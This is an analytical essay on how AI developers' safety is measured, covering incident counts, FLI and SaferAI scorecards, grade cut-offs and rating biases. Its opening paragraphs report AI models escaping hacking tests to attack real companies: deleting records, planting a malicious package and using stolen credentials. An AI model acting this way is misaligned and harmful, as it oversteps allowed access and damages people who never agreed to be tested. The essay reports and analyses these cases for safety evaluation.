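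The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on in all four runs, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck.

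Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, if the published accounts are complete. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive, Heather Adkins, as saying that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. But three cases are weak evidence that Gemini reliably stops, since a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three.

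Less is known about Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1. Citing unnamed sources, The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model had changed another company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had in earlier incidents, and promised a full retrospective.

According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors let the Anthropic and Meta models reach the internet, whereas an OpenAI agent got out through a previously unknown software flaw. This makes no difference to the owner of a hacked database, but for the engineers who build test environments it is a difference of kind. They can prevent the first type of incident by checking the connections, but preventing the second requires an environment that can withstand a capable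 attacker.

Anthropic called its incidents more serious than anything it had previously reported, but not "a new kind of misalignment", because the models had shown milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier tests. Treating this as a difference of degree seems right for a researcher who wants to know what is wrong with the models. A regulator may still see a difference of kind, because people who had never agreed to take part in a test now had to be told that someone had broken into their systems.

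### What a count of incidents measures

Ranking the developers by number of incidents is close to worthless. By that measure, Meta did best with one, Google came next with three and Anthropic did worst with four. It is also unclear what to count. Anthropic's total is four by incident but seven by test run. The AI incident monitor kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has at least three entries covering the single Meta case. The AI-generated summary in one entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), refers to modified systems, while the summary in another, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), states that no damage occurred. The third, *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines the incident with an unrelated court case. The separate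 AI Incident Database lists the Meta case once, on its *Muse Spark 1.1* page.

It can also be unclear which organization an incident should be attributed to. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of these cases, quotes AISI's account of its own tests in July. In 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most involved Mythos 5, but some involved an OpenAI model. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the case separately from the company's own incidents. Someone counting incidents could reasonably attribute the case to AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI or all three.

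Dividing by the number of tests does not solve the problem. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, and found seven bad runs in total, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 3,000 between July and September because the search was wider, not because the models had become that much safer. A developer that never tests its models for hacking ability will have no incidents of this type, however dangerous its models are.

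The number of publicly known incidents is the number that happened, multiplied by the share that someone found and the share of those that someone disclosed. A developer that has 4 incidents, finds them all and publishes them all will report 4. A developer that has 20, finds half of them and publishes a tenth of those will report 1. Ranking the two by published totals would make the second developer look safer, even though it had five times as many incidents.

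Hospitals have had the same problem. In the 1990s, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams on hospital wards had more recorded medication errors, probably because their nurses felt freer to report them.

The number of incidents the public knows about depends partly on each company's own rule for disclosure. According to Willison, Google knew about its incidents in July but said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Under a rule like that, Anthropic might not have disclosed the incident with its research model, which also stopped. OpenAI's total also depends heavily on outsiders. Willison notes that independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library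 of software packages, in May.

Disclosing an incident does not make the models' behavior less serious, and it lets the company describe the incident first. In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). It withdrew that judgment in September because it had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and now thought the models had disregarded strong evidence that they were not. Outsiders can check part of this because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR. They have to rely largely on Google's word for its more flattering account of Gemini.

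A legal duty to report would make the totals easier to compare. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter about the Meta incident, and the letter called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The law would need to define an incident, or companies would keep using their own rules for what counts as one.

Testing models in the same situation and counting what they do is a more informative way to compare them. Anthropic built a simulation of the kind of misconfigured exercise that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems. Still, these rates do not depend on which incidents each developer disclosed, and an outside body could run the same trials on Gemini and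 Muse Spark.

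## What a safety score is measured against

An outside body that ran identical trials on every model would still need a *reference point*, something to compare the results with, to turn them into a score. Suppose a man runs a 10-kilometre race in 50 minutes. He is a little over half as fast as the world record holder, well inside the organisers' limit of 75 minutes, and the fastest runner in his village. All three statements are true, but he will probably mention only the last because it flatters him most.

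People who score AI developers can compare them with an ideal, a fixed minimum standard or one another. Comparing them with an ideal shows how much work remains. But if every developer is far from it, all the scores are near the bottom, and the worst developer can excuse itself by pointing out that nobody did well.

A fixed minimum standard, like a driving test, shows who is good enough for a given purpose. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that companies did not meet the standard set by the European Union's code of practice for AI, because they lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. A pass or fail doesn't show how far each company is from the standard, and the standard can become outdated. Security that was adequate for a model that could barely write a working program may be far too weak for Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands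 of previously unknown software flaws.

Comparing developers with one another helps customers choose between them. It also shows that a practice is feasible, because another developer has already adopted it. But it can make the top-ranked developer look good even if its safety is poor, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "grading on a curve", and a company can rise in the ranking without improving. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud got a D- in the Future of Life Institute's index, the lowest grade of the eight companies. In July 2026 it got another D- but ranked sixth of nine, because xAI and DeepSeek had dropped to an F and Mistral, which was new to the index, also got an F.

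### Twelve frameworks against an ideal

SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks compares them with an ideal drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of its 65 weighted criteria is whether a company states how much risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of money for cyberattacks. For each criterion, the researchers chose one of seven scores:

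| Score | How the framework treats the practice |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with few details |
| 50% | Has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Covers it in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Covers it comprehensively, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard in every respect |

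A framework scores higher for firm promises ("we will") than for vague ones ("we may consider"). The scoring scale has smaller steps at its two ends than in the middle, because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish a framework that ignores a practice from one that barely mentions it than to distinguish two middling efforts.

SaferAI calls its criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and does not present them as something the industry can achieve today. It chose them because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. That is a good reason to use a demanding ideal, but a low score against that ideal does not prove a company neglected something it could easily have done. SaferAI notes that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

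The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less, and none exceeds 50% in any of the four dimensions. Semafor concluded that AI companies are "nowhere near having strong risk management practices", including those that advertise their safety, like Anthropic. That conclusion is fair when the companies are measured against the ideal, but it leaves out that Anthropic's score is more than four times Cohere's.

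### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling makes those differences easier to see. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 90% and 10%, and another scores 0% and 50%, so their averages are 50% and 25%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 90% and 50%, so the peer ceiling is 70%.

SaferAI gives two figures for the real ceiling, 54% in its results and 51% in its discussion. Each is the average of four equally weighted dimensions. In the results, the ceilings for these dimensions are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, which average about 54%. The discussion uses 28% instead of 39% for the analysis of risks, which lowers the average to 51%. OpenAI also scored 28% in that dimension, so someone may have used the best single company's score instead of combining the best practices. The 54% figure therefore fits the definition better, but using 51% makes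 little difference to how the companies compare with the ceiling.

| | Score | Share of a 51% ceiling | Share of a 54% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 67% | 63% |
| Median | 18% | 35% | 33% |
| Cohere | 8% | 16% | 15% |

Anthropic's framework now gets about two-thirds of the points that existing practices could earn, while the median is about a third and Cohere's is about a sixth. Someone who saw only these shares would probably describe the industry as varied, with one or two respectable companies, rather than as uniformly weak. But the recalculation adds no information about how the companies compare, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order and ratios unchanged. It only widens the gap between Anthropic and Cohere from 26 points to about 50. A writer can create either impression by choosing the denominator, so it is best to give both the original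 score and the ceiling.

The ceiling, which is the score for all the companies' best practices combined, shows how much companies could improve by copying each other. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is only 20%, so most companies could do much better by adopting rules that others have already written. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, so companies that want to go much further will have to develop something new.

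But measuring companies against the highest score among their peers can also hide a failure they all share. No company scores above 10% for having a process to discover entirely new types of risk, so a company that scores 10% matches the best of its peers even though it does almost nothing to discover such risks.

The ceiling also depends on which companies are in the study. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scores 90% for having a committee of managers responsible for risk. Meta scores 25%, and the other ten score 0%. If SaferAI had left G42 out, the ceiling on this criterion would have fallen to 25%, and every other company would have looked closer to good practice without changing what it does.

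G42 is not an isolated case. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as the leading developers scored highest. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, but SaferAI also suggests that smaller companies can make ambitious promises more easily because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

### What 37% would mean

The reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* who asked what 37% would mean had first called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as carrying real information, and one of the designers of AI Lab Watch said they also help readers find the parts worth reading, usually those where companies differ most or where the scores are unusually high or low.

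These are good reasons to publish numbers, but readers still need to know what the numbers are measured against. Stein-Perlman scores companies against a list of desirable actions, so 100% presumably describes a company that does everything on the list. A score of 37% would then measure how far a company is from that ideal. Readers used to school exams are likely to see it as a failing mark, although nobody has set a pass mark. A sentence beside the scores explaining what would earn 100%, and whether any company could achieve it today, would prevent much of the confusion.

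SaferAI's seven descriptions are more helpful in this respect, because two people who disagree about whether a page of a framework deserves 25% or 50% will both know what they are disagreeing about. SaferAI admits that the boundary between those two scores is not always sharp.

### Six companies on the floor

Statisticians say a measure has a *floor effect* when many cases receive the lowest possible score, so the score no longer shows how they differ. For example, kitchen scales that show nothing below 5 grams give the same reading for a pinch of salt and an empty bowl.

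FLI's domain on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of future AI systems, has a clear floor effect. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. (FLI's key findings state that no company exceeds a C-, but the tables in the full report and in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary have D+ as the highest grade. The statement is literally true either way, though it would lead most readers to think that someone had got a C-.)

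FLI has good reasons for using an absolute standard here. It wants to hold every company to the same expectations, whatever its size or location. It also argues that failures in this domain could be irreversible and affect the whole world, so a company's plan should match its ambitions and how soon it hopes to achieve them. A small company that intends to build superintelligence in five years needs as good a plan as a large one. Grading on a curve would give an A to the best of nine inadequate plans.

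On FLI's grading scale, an F means a company has no credible strategy, and a D means its strategy is weak, with vague or incomplete plans. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. On a strict reading, all nine companies might have got an F. The reviewers seem to have given credit for research partly so that the grades would still show some difference between companies.

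They could have found differences among the other six companies too. FLI's evidence includes how many publications on technical safety each company produced from 2023 to May 2026, and what each company does to monitor models used by its own staff.

| Company with an F | Safety publications | Monitoring of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 9 | Promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk, with summaries for the authorities where appropriate |
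| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No public plan |
| Z.ai | 0 | No public plan, but told FLI that it logs all internal use and checks it for abnormal activity |
| xAI | 0 | No public plan |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No public plan |
| Mistral | 0 | No public plan |

These differences are small compared with the gap to the leaders. Anthropic has 46 publications on the same list, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Publication counts also don't measure quality, and four of the six companies also help outside researchers by publishing their models' weights. Still, an official deciding which company to contact first about monitoring would want to know that Meta, unlike Mistral, has made a promise.

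A floor also hides change, because a company can improve and still get an F, and one that already has an F can't get a lower grade if it gets worse. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave an F in this domain to five of seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A year later, OpenAI's grade rose to a D+. Meta got another F, although reviewers noted that it had started to engage with the risks, and its new framework covers loss of control for the first time. The same framework weakened a promise to stop work on a model that reached the most dangerous level, so people may disagree about whether Meta improved overall, and the two Fs don't settle the question. xAI also got another F, although FLI found no evidence that the company had continued its early work on the problem.

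FLI could show more of this without changing the requirements for an A. It publishes only a letter grade for each domain, and an F covers every average below 0.7. Publishing the decimal averages would show whether any reviewer had given Meta a better grade than Mistral. FLI could also divide the F into steps, for example by separating companies that have published nothing from those with some research but no plan.

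Finer grades help only when the developers being graded differ. FLI found no public strategy, monitoring plan or safety research from either DeepSeek or Mistral, so there is little basis for giving them different grades in this domain.

### When the standard itself should rise

AI safety standards have to rise as models become more capable, because measures that are adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) builds this requirement into its grades.

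Their rubric has seven criteria, including credibility (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), compliance (whether the company is likely to follow it) and external scrutiny. Graders give the framework a letter from A to F on each criterion, based on how fully it satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. The effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes" at a C and not commensurate at a D.

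Alaga and colleagues also do not tie credibility to what companies do now. They accept that the ideal framework might forbid training any of the most advanced models until someone can formally verify that the models are safe. A company could therefore copy all its peers' best practices and still fall far short of an A.

The stakes grow as models become more capable, so a framework could fall from a C to a D even if its text stayed the same. The lower grade would be correct, but anyone who saw only the two letters would think the company had weakened its promises. According to the paper that proposes the rubric, graders may also find it hard to tell the six grades apart, so a drop of one letter might not even mean that the stakes had risen.

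The European Union had a similar problem with its energy label for household appliances, except that the crowding was at the top. The label began in the 1990s with grades from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to get. Eventually, A+ was the worst grade most new fridges could legally have, although a shopper could easily have mistaken it for one of the best.

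In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale on energy labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. It set the new requirements so high that hardly any product would get an A at first, which left room for later improvements. A fridge that had been an A+++ could become a C while using the same amount of electricity. Under the rules, the European Commission must consider another reset when further progress is likely and either 30% of the products sold in a category have reached an A or half have reached an A or a B.

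AI scorecards need more room at the bottom of their scales. They already have enough at the top, since FLI has yet to give any company an overall grade above C+. They could still copy the EU's practice of announcing in advance what would trigger a new scale, so that a company could not dismiss a stricter standard as an attempt to deny it a good grade. The EU's energy label also gives a fridge's electricity use in kilowatt-hours, which doesn't depend on where the grade boundaries fall. Scorecards could similarly report plain facts about a developer, such as whether an outside auditor has checked its framework.

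### Raising the standard without losing the trend

Scorers can raise their standard and still show change over time if they apply both the old and the new standard for one edition of the scorecard. Suppose a developer scores 60 in 2026. In 2027 the scorers introduce a stricter standard but also score the developer under the old one.

| Year | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | |
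| 2027 | 70 | 45 |
| 2028 | | 55 |

If the scorers published only the score under the current standard each year, readers would see 60, 45 and 55 and conclude that the developer got worse and then partly recovered. With both scores for 2027, readers can see that it improved each year. The drop from 70 to 45 measures how much stricter the standard became for this developer. The drop may be different for other developers, so the scorers need to grade each one under both standards.

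SaferAI's ratings show what happens without this overlap. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced a system that scored companies out of 5, with anything above 4 counting as strong risk management. The first ratings covered all of a company's public documents. SaferAI later switched to percentages and assessed only the safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. Semafor nevertheless described the 2024 and 2025 ratings as the same analysis and reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind. Some of that change may have come from the new method. SaferAI now intends to keep its method fixed, which will make the trend clearer as long as the criteria remain suitable.

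FLI has kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, but the standard could still rise if the reviewers come to expect more. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. The company may have stayed about the same, or it may have improved about as fast as the reviewers' expectations rose.

FLI could find out by having its reviewers regrade some of the 2025 evidence alongside the new evidence, ideally without dates or company names. If Anthropic's old evidence now earned only 2.3, the company would have improved by 0.36 points on the 2026 standard, with almost none of that improvement visible in the published scores. If the old evidence still earned 2.64, Anthropic would have barely changed. Reviewers might still recognise the company, but regrading a few old safety frameworks would take little work, since the documents are public and no longer change.

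## How cut-offs and letter grades change what readers see

Regrading old evidence could show whether a company has improved, but many readers would never see the result because news reports on FLI's index often give a company's letter grade without its score. The letter depends on the *cut-offs*, the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins. Two companies with nearly equal scores can therefore get different letters, while two companies whose scores are much further apart can get the same letter.

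### Where each letter starts

A company's average usually falls between the values of two letters, such as 2.0 for a C and 2.3 for a C+. Results from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show that it rounds down rather than to the nearest letter. The four editions of its index contain 30 overall scores, starting with six in *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and in all 30 cases the company got the highest letter whose value it had reached. For example, FLI gave Google DeepMind a C-, which is worth 1.7, for a score of 1.76 in July 2025.

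| Letter | Scores that earn it | Companies in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B- | 2.70 to 2.99 | None |
| C+ | 2.30 to 2.69 | Anthropic (2.66) |
| C | 2.00 to 2.29 | OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) |
| C- | 1.70 to 1.99 | None |
| D+ | 1.30 to 1.69 | Meta (1.32) |
| D | 1.00 to 1.29 | None |
| D- | 0.70 to 0.99 | Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) |
| F | Below 0.70 | xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47), Mistral (0.33) |

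OpenAI and Google DeepMind both get a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart, almost the widest gap possible within that grade. OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+, and Google DeepMind is 0.01 above the lowest score that earns a C. Anthropic is only 0.04 short of a B-. At the bottom, xAI's failing score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's passing score (0.22 away) than to Mistral's failing score (0.32 away).

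If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would get a better grade from the same reviews. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail.

Rounding down makes sense if a letter is a standard that a company has to reach, like the pass mark in an exam, but less so if the letter is meant to summarize what the reviewers thought. A company that scored 2.3, a C+, in five domains and 2.0 in the sixth would average 2.25 and get a C overall.

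FLI's domain grades seem to follow the same rule, which can mislead anyone who uses them to check the overall ranking. In July 2026, FLI ranked Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, but their domain letters give the opposite order. Z.ai's six letters were worth 3.4 points in total, an average of 0.57, while Alibaba Cloud's were worth 4.1 points, an average of 0.68. The orders differ because FLI averages the domain scores before rounding them. Z.ai lost about 1.9 points to rounding across its six domains, and Alibaba Cloud lost about 1.1. Three of Z.ai's letters are Fs, and an F covers the widest range of scores.

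### OpenAI's change of grade

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C. Among the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI's score changed less than any other except Anthropic's.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | Change in letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ to C |
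| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D to D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F |

Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far as OpenAI's, and Alibaba Cloud's fell nearly four times as far, but both kept their letter grades while OpenAI's dropped. The scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's July report uses arrows to show trends since the previous edition, and these match changes in letter grade. OpenAI therefore has the same downward arrow as DeepSeek, whose score fell about 18 times as far as OpenAI's, while Alibaba Cloud has no arrow.

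The single arrow also doesn't show how mixed OpenAI's results were. Between the Future of Life Institute's December and July grades, OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+ for risk assessment, from a C+ to a C for governance, and from a B to a B- for information sharing. It rose from a C- to a C for current harms and from a D to a D+ for existential safety. A customer worried about current harms could reasonably see these results as progress.

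A fall of 0.18 in one of the six domains is enough to lower the overall score by 0.03. If four reviewers graded that domain (FLI does not publish the number), one of them changing a B to a C+ could account for the whole fall. Two reviewers also left the panel between editions and one joined, so OpenAI could have lost its C+ without doing anything differently.

### How the news reported the letters

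FLI's cut-offs gave some companies with different scores the same letter grade, and some reports presented those companies as level. Lee (2025), in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the highest grade, a C+, and that Google DeepMind had a C. OpenAI's score was 0.36 below Anthropic's but only 0.23 above Google DeepMind's. Seven months later, Axios reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind had grown slightly by then, from 0.23 to 0.27, but readers of both articles could easily conclude that OpenAI had fallen from a tie with Anthropic to a tie with Google DeepMind.

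Enterprise DNA, a site that advises businesses on technology, wrote that OpenAI had "slipped from C+". This is accurate, and "slipped" is suitably mild, but a manager choosing a supplier might still take the change of letter as a reason to look elsewhere.

Letters don't always mislead. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, also used only letters, but put three companies with a C+ or C in one group and five with "Ds or a D-" in another. These groups match the December 2025 scores well, since third and fourth place were 0.91 apart and neighbours within each group were at most 0.36 apart. Sabina Nong, an FLI investigator quoted in The American Bazaar, described the results as "two clusters of companies". The Independent wrote that Alibaba Cloud came "just behind" DeepSeek, which describes the 0.04 gap between them better than the letters D and D- do.

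Headlines about the top grade vary in how much they depend on a cut-off. eWeek's "No Major AI Lab Tops C+" would have been false if Anthropic had scored 0.04 points higher, a difference too small to make anyone noticeably safer. A headline listed on the Future of Life Institute's website ends with "Nobody Gets an A". A small change in score would not make that claim false, because Anthropic would need another 1.04 points even for an A-.

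### How much information a cut-off loses

Replacing a scale with a few categories tends to weaken the correlations researchers find. A correlation is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. "On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables" (2002), by the psychologist Robert MacCallum and colleagues, considers a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, such as height. If researchers split people into a tall half and a short half, the correlation between height and anything else shrinks, on average, to √(2/π), or about 80%, of what it was.

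Suppose a safety score has a correlation of 0.50 with how well companies avoid serious accidents. Someone who knows only whether each company's score is in the top or bottom half will find a correlation of about 0.40. The share of the variation in accidents that the score accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 25% to 16%. The same type of calculation gives the loss for other ways of dividing the scale.

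| What readers know about each company | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| Its exact score | 100% |
| Which fifth it is in | 94% |
| Which third it is in | 89% |
| Which half it is in | 80% |
| Whether it is in the top tenth | 58% |

Most of the loss of information therefore comes from having very few categories, or from a cut-off far from the middle. When FLI's nine overall letters from July 2026 are converted back into grade points, their correlation with the scores is 0.98, compared with 0.70 if only pass or fail is recorded. The letters summarize the whole industry well and can mislead only about companies near a cut-off. OpenAI is one of those companies, so its letter is a poor guide to whether it got worse.

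Medical researchers often divide patients into groups with high and low values of some measurement. Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei argued against this in their 2006 paper "Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression: A Bad Idea". In a related note, Altman and Royston compared splitting at the median to throwing away a third of the data. The 2006 paper also warns against searching the data for the cut-off that gives the most striking result, because this makes differences between the groups look larger and more certain than they are.

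Companies and journalists can pick a scorecard cut-off after seeing the results. Anthropic could advertise itself as the only company to score above 2.5, and Google DeepMind could advertise itself as one of only three above 2.0. Both statements are true, but a cut-off is more trustworthy if someone chose it beforehand for a reason.

MacCallum and colleagues object to dividing a continuous scale and treating the pieces as natural groups, but they allow an exception for cases that really fall into distinct groups. For example, a scorecard that separates companies with a published safety framework from those without one loses no information on that question, because a company either has published one or has not.

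### How readers make their own categories

Even when people see the full scale, they tend to simplify it. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested this in "The Binary Bias" (2018), a series of studies with 1,851 participants. Participants looked at sets of evidence, such as the results of several scientific studies or the bars of a chart, and gave an overall judgment. They tended to sort the evidence into two groups, for and against, and compare the sizes of the groups, giving too little weight to how strong each piece of evidence was. The same habit affected their decisions about health, money and public policy.

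Customer reviews are a simple example. A kettle rated 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 stars has the same average, 3.2, as one rated 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, but the second has three good reviews and the first has only two. In ten studies reported in "Seeing Stars" (2018), Fisher, George Newman and Ravi Dhar found that people generally preferred products like the second kettle, treating a 5 much like a 4 and a 1 much like a 2.

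These experiments did not involve AI scorecards, but the bias could affect someone reading one. Z.ai has an F in three domains and Alibaba Cloud in two, so a reader who counts Fs will think that Alibaba Cloud is clearly ahead, although their overall scores are almost equal. A reader who counts anything below a C as bad will find that Meta and Mistral both did badly in all six domains, and may then treat them as equals even though Meta's score is four times Mistral's.

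People can also move a category's boundary without noticing. In "Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment" (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers gradually cut this share to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the change or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed the category.

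The effect also appeared in judgments closer to grading a company. Participants looking for threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening once the threatening ones became rare. Others acted as an ethics committee reviewing proposed scientific studies, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones became rarer.

Reviewers may start to fail companies they would once have passed if AI developers improve. The more worrying possibility is that reviewers become more lenient as developers get worse. Four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, and a reviewer who has read four weak promises may find a fifth acceptable.

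Feedback may help prevent this. Wenyi Lyu and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task but told some participants after each answer whether they were right. These participants did not widen the category as blue dots became rare, and instead became more reluctant to call a dot blue. Nobody can tell FLI's reviewers the correct grade for a company, but FLI could give them a few old cases with agreed grades to read before they start.

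### Why a grader might want broad categories

The loss of information is not always a mistake. Economists have found two situations in which a grader does better by publishing less.

The first concerns effort. Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos, in "Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?" (2010), consider students who care mainly about how they rank against their classmates. Suppose a class has one strong student and one weak one, and luck decides where each of them lands within these ranges:

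| | Score if they work hard | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 90 to 100 | 80 to 90 |
| Weak student | 70 to 80 | 60 to 70 |

If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student always comes first and the weak one always comes second, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher publishes only letters, with an A from 95, a B from 65 and a C below that, both have a reason to work. If the strong student works hard, they get an A about half the time and beat the weak student. If they don't, they always get a B, which the weak student may get too. Working guarantees the weak student a B, which is a tie whenever the strong student misses the A. The example also matches another of Dubey and Geanakoplos's conclusions, that when students differ widely in ability, the teacher should give fewer As than there are strong students.

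AI developers also differ widely. If FLI published only scores and Anthropic cared only about being first, Anthropic could have dropped from 2.66 to 2.29 in July and still beaten OpenAI. If FLI published only letters, that drop would have tied the two companies at C. The B- just above Anthropic's score also gives it something to aim for.

The argument depends on companies caring about their rank, but some may care about the score itself or about neither. It also depends on whatever raises the grade being worth doing, which was not true of the brochures law schools printed to impress the people who rated them. FLI's website lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and some of them, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, mainly require writing something down.

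The second situation concerns who agrees to be graded. Many certifiers measure quality precisely but announce only that a product has passed. In "Coarse Grades: Informing the Public by Withholding Information" (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen argue that certifiers do this because precise grades deter applicants of middling quality.

Suppose that companies' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that applying for a grade costs a company as much as losing 45 points of reputation. (These numbers are invented, and the cost is high to make the effect clear.) If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies above 90 apply. The public assumes that the rest average 45, so a company at 60 would gain just 15 points by revealing its score, which is less than the cost of applying. If the certifier instead publishes only a pass for companies above 50, the public assumes that a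 company with a pass is at 75 and one without it is at 25. The company at 60 now gains 50 points by applying, so it and every other company in the top half apply.

The public is better informed by pass/fail grades than by exact scores, although the certifier says less about each company. With exact scores, people know the top tenth precisely but can only guess 45 for everyone else, so they are wrong by about 20 points on average. Pass/fail grades reduce the average error to 12.5 points.

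FLI has less reason to withhold scores, since it grades companies from public documents and doesn't need their consent. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is more relevant to voluntary audits, in which a developer gives outsiders access to its staff and unreleased models. A company that expects 58 out of 100 may refuse an audit with a published score but accept one that ends in a certificate. If a law made audits compulsory, the auditor would no longer need to be vague to get companies to take part, and could publish the score.

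### Restaurant grades

Grade cut-offs can affect a company's income, as they did for restaurants in Los Angeles County. In 1998, the county began to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade card near the entrance. An inspection score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number itself. "The Effect of Information on Product Quality" (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

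An owner therefore gained far more by moving from 89 to 90 than from 90 to 91. After the county introduced the cards, scores bunched at or just above 90, with surprisingly few in the high 80s. Some owners probably fixed just enough to get an A. But inspectors also decide how many points to take off, and one who finds 11 points' worth of faults may take off only 10 so that the owner gets an A. Because some of the rise in scores could come from such leniency, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, and estimated that the cards had cut them by 20%.

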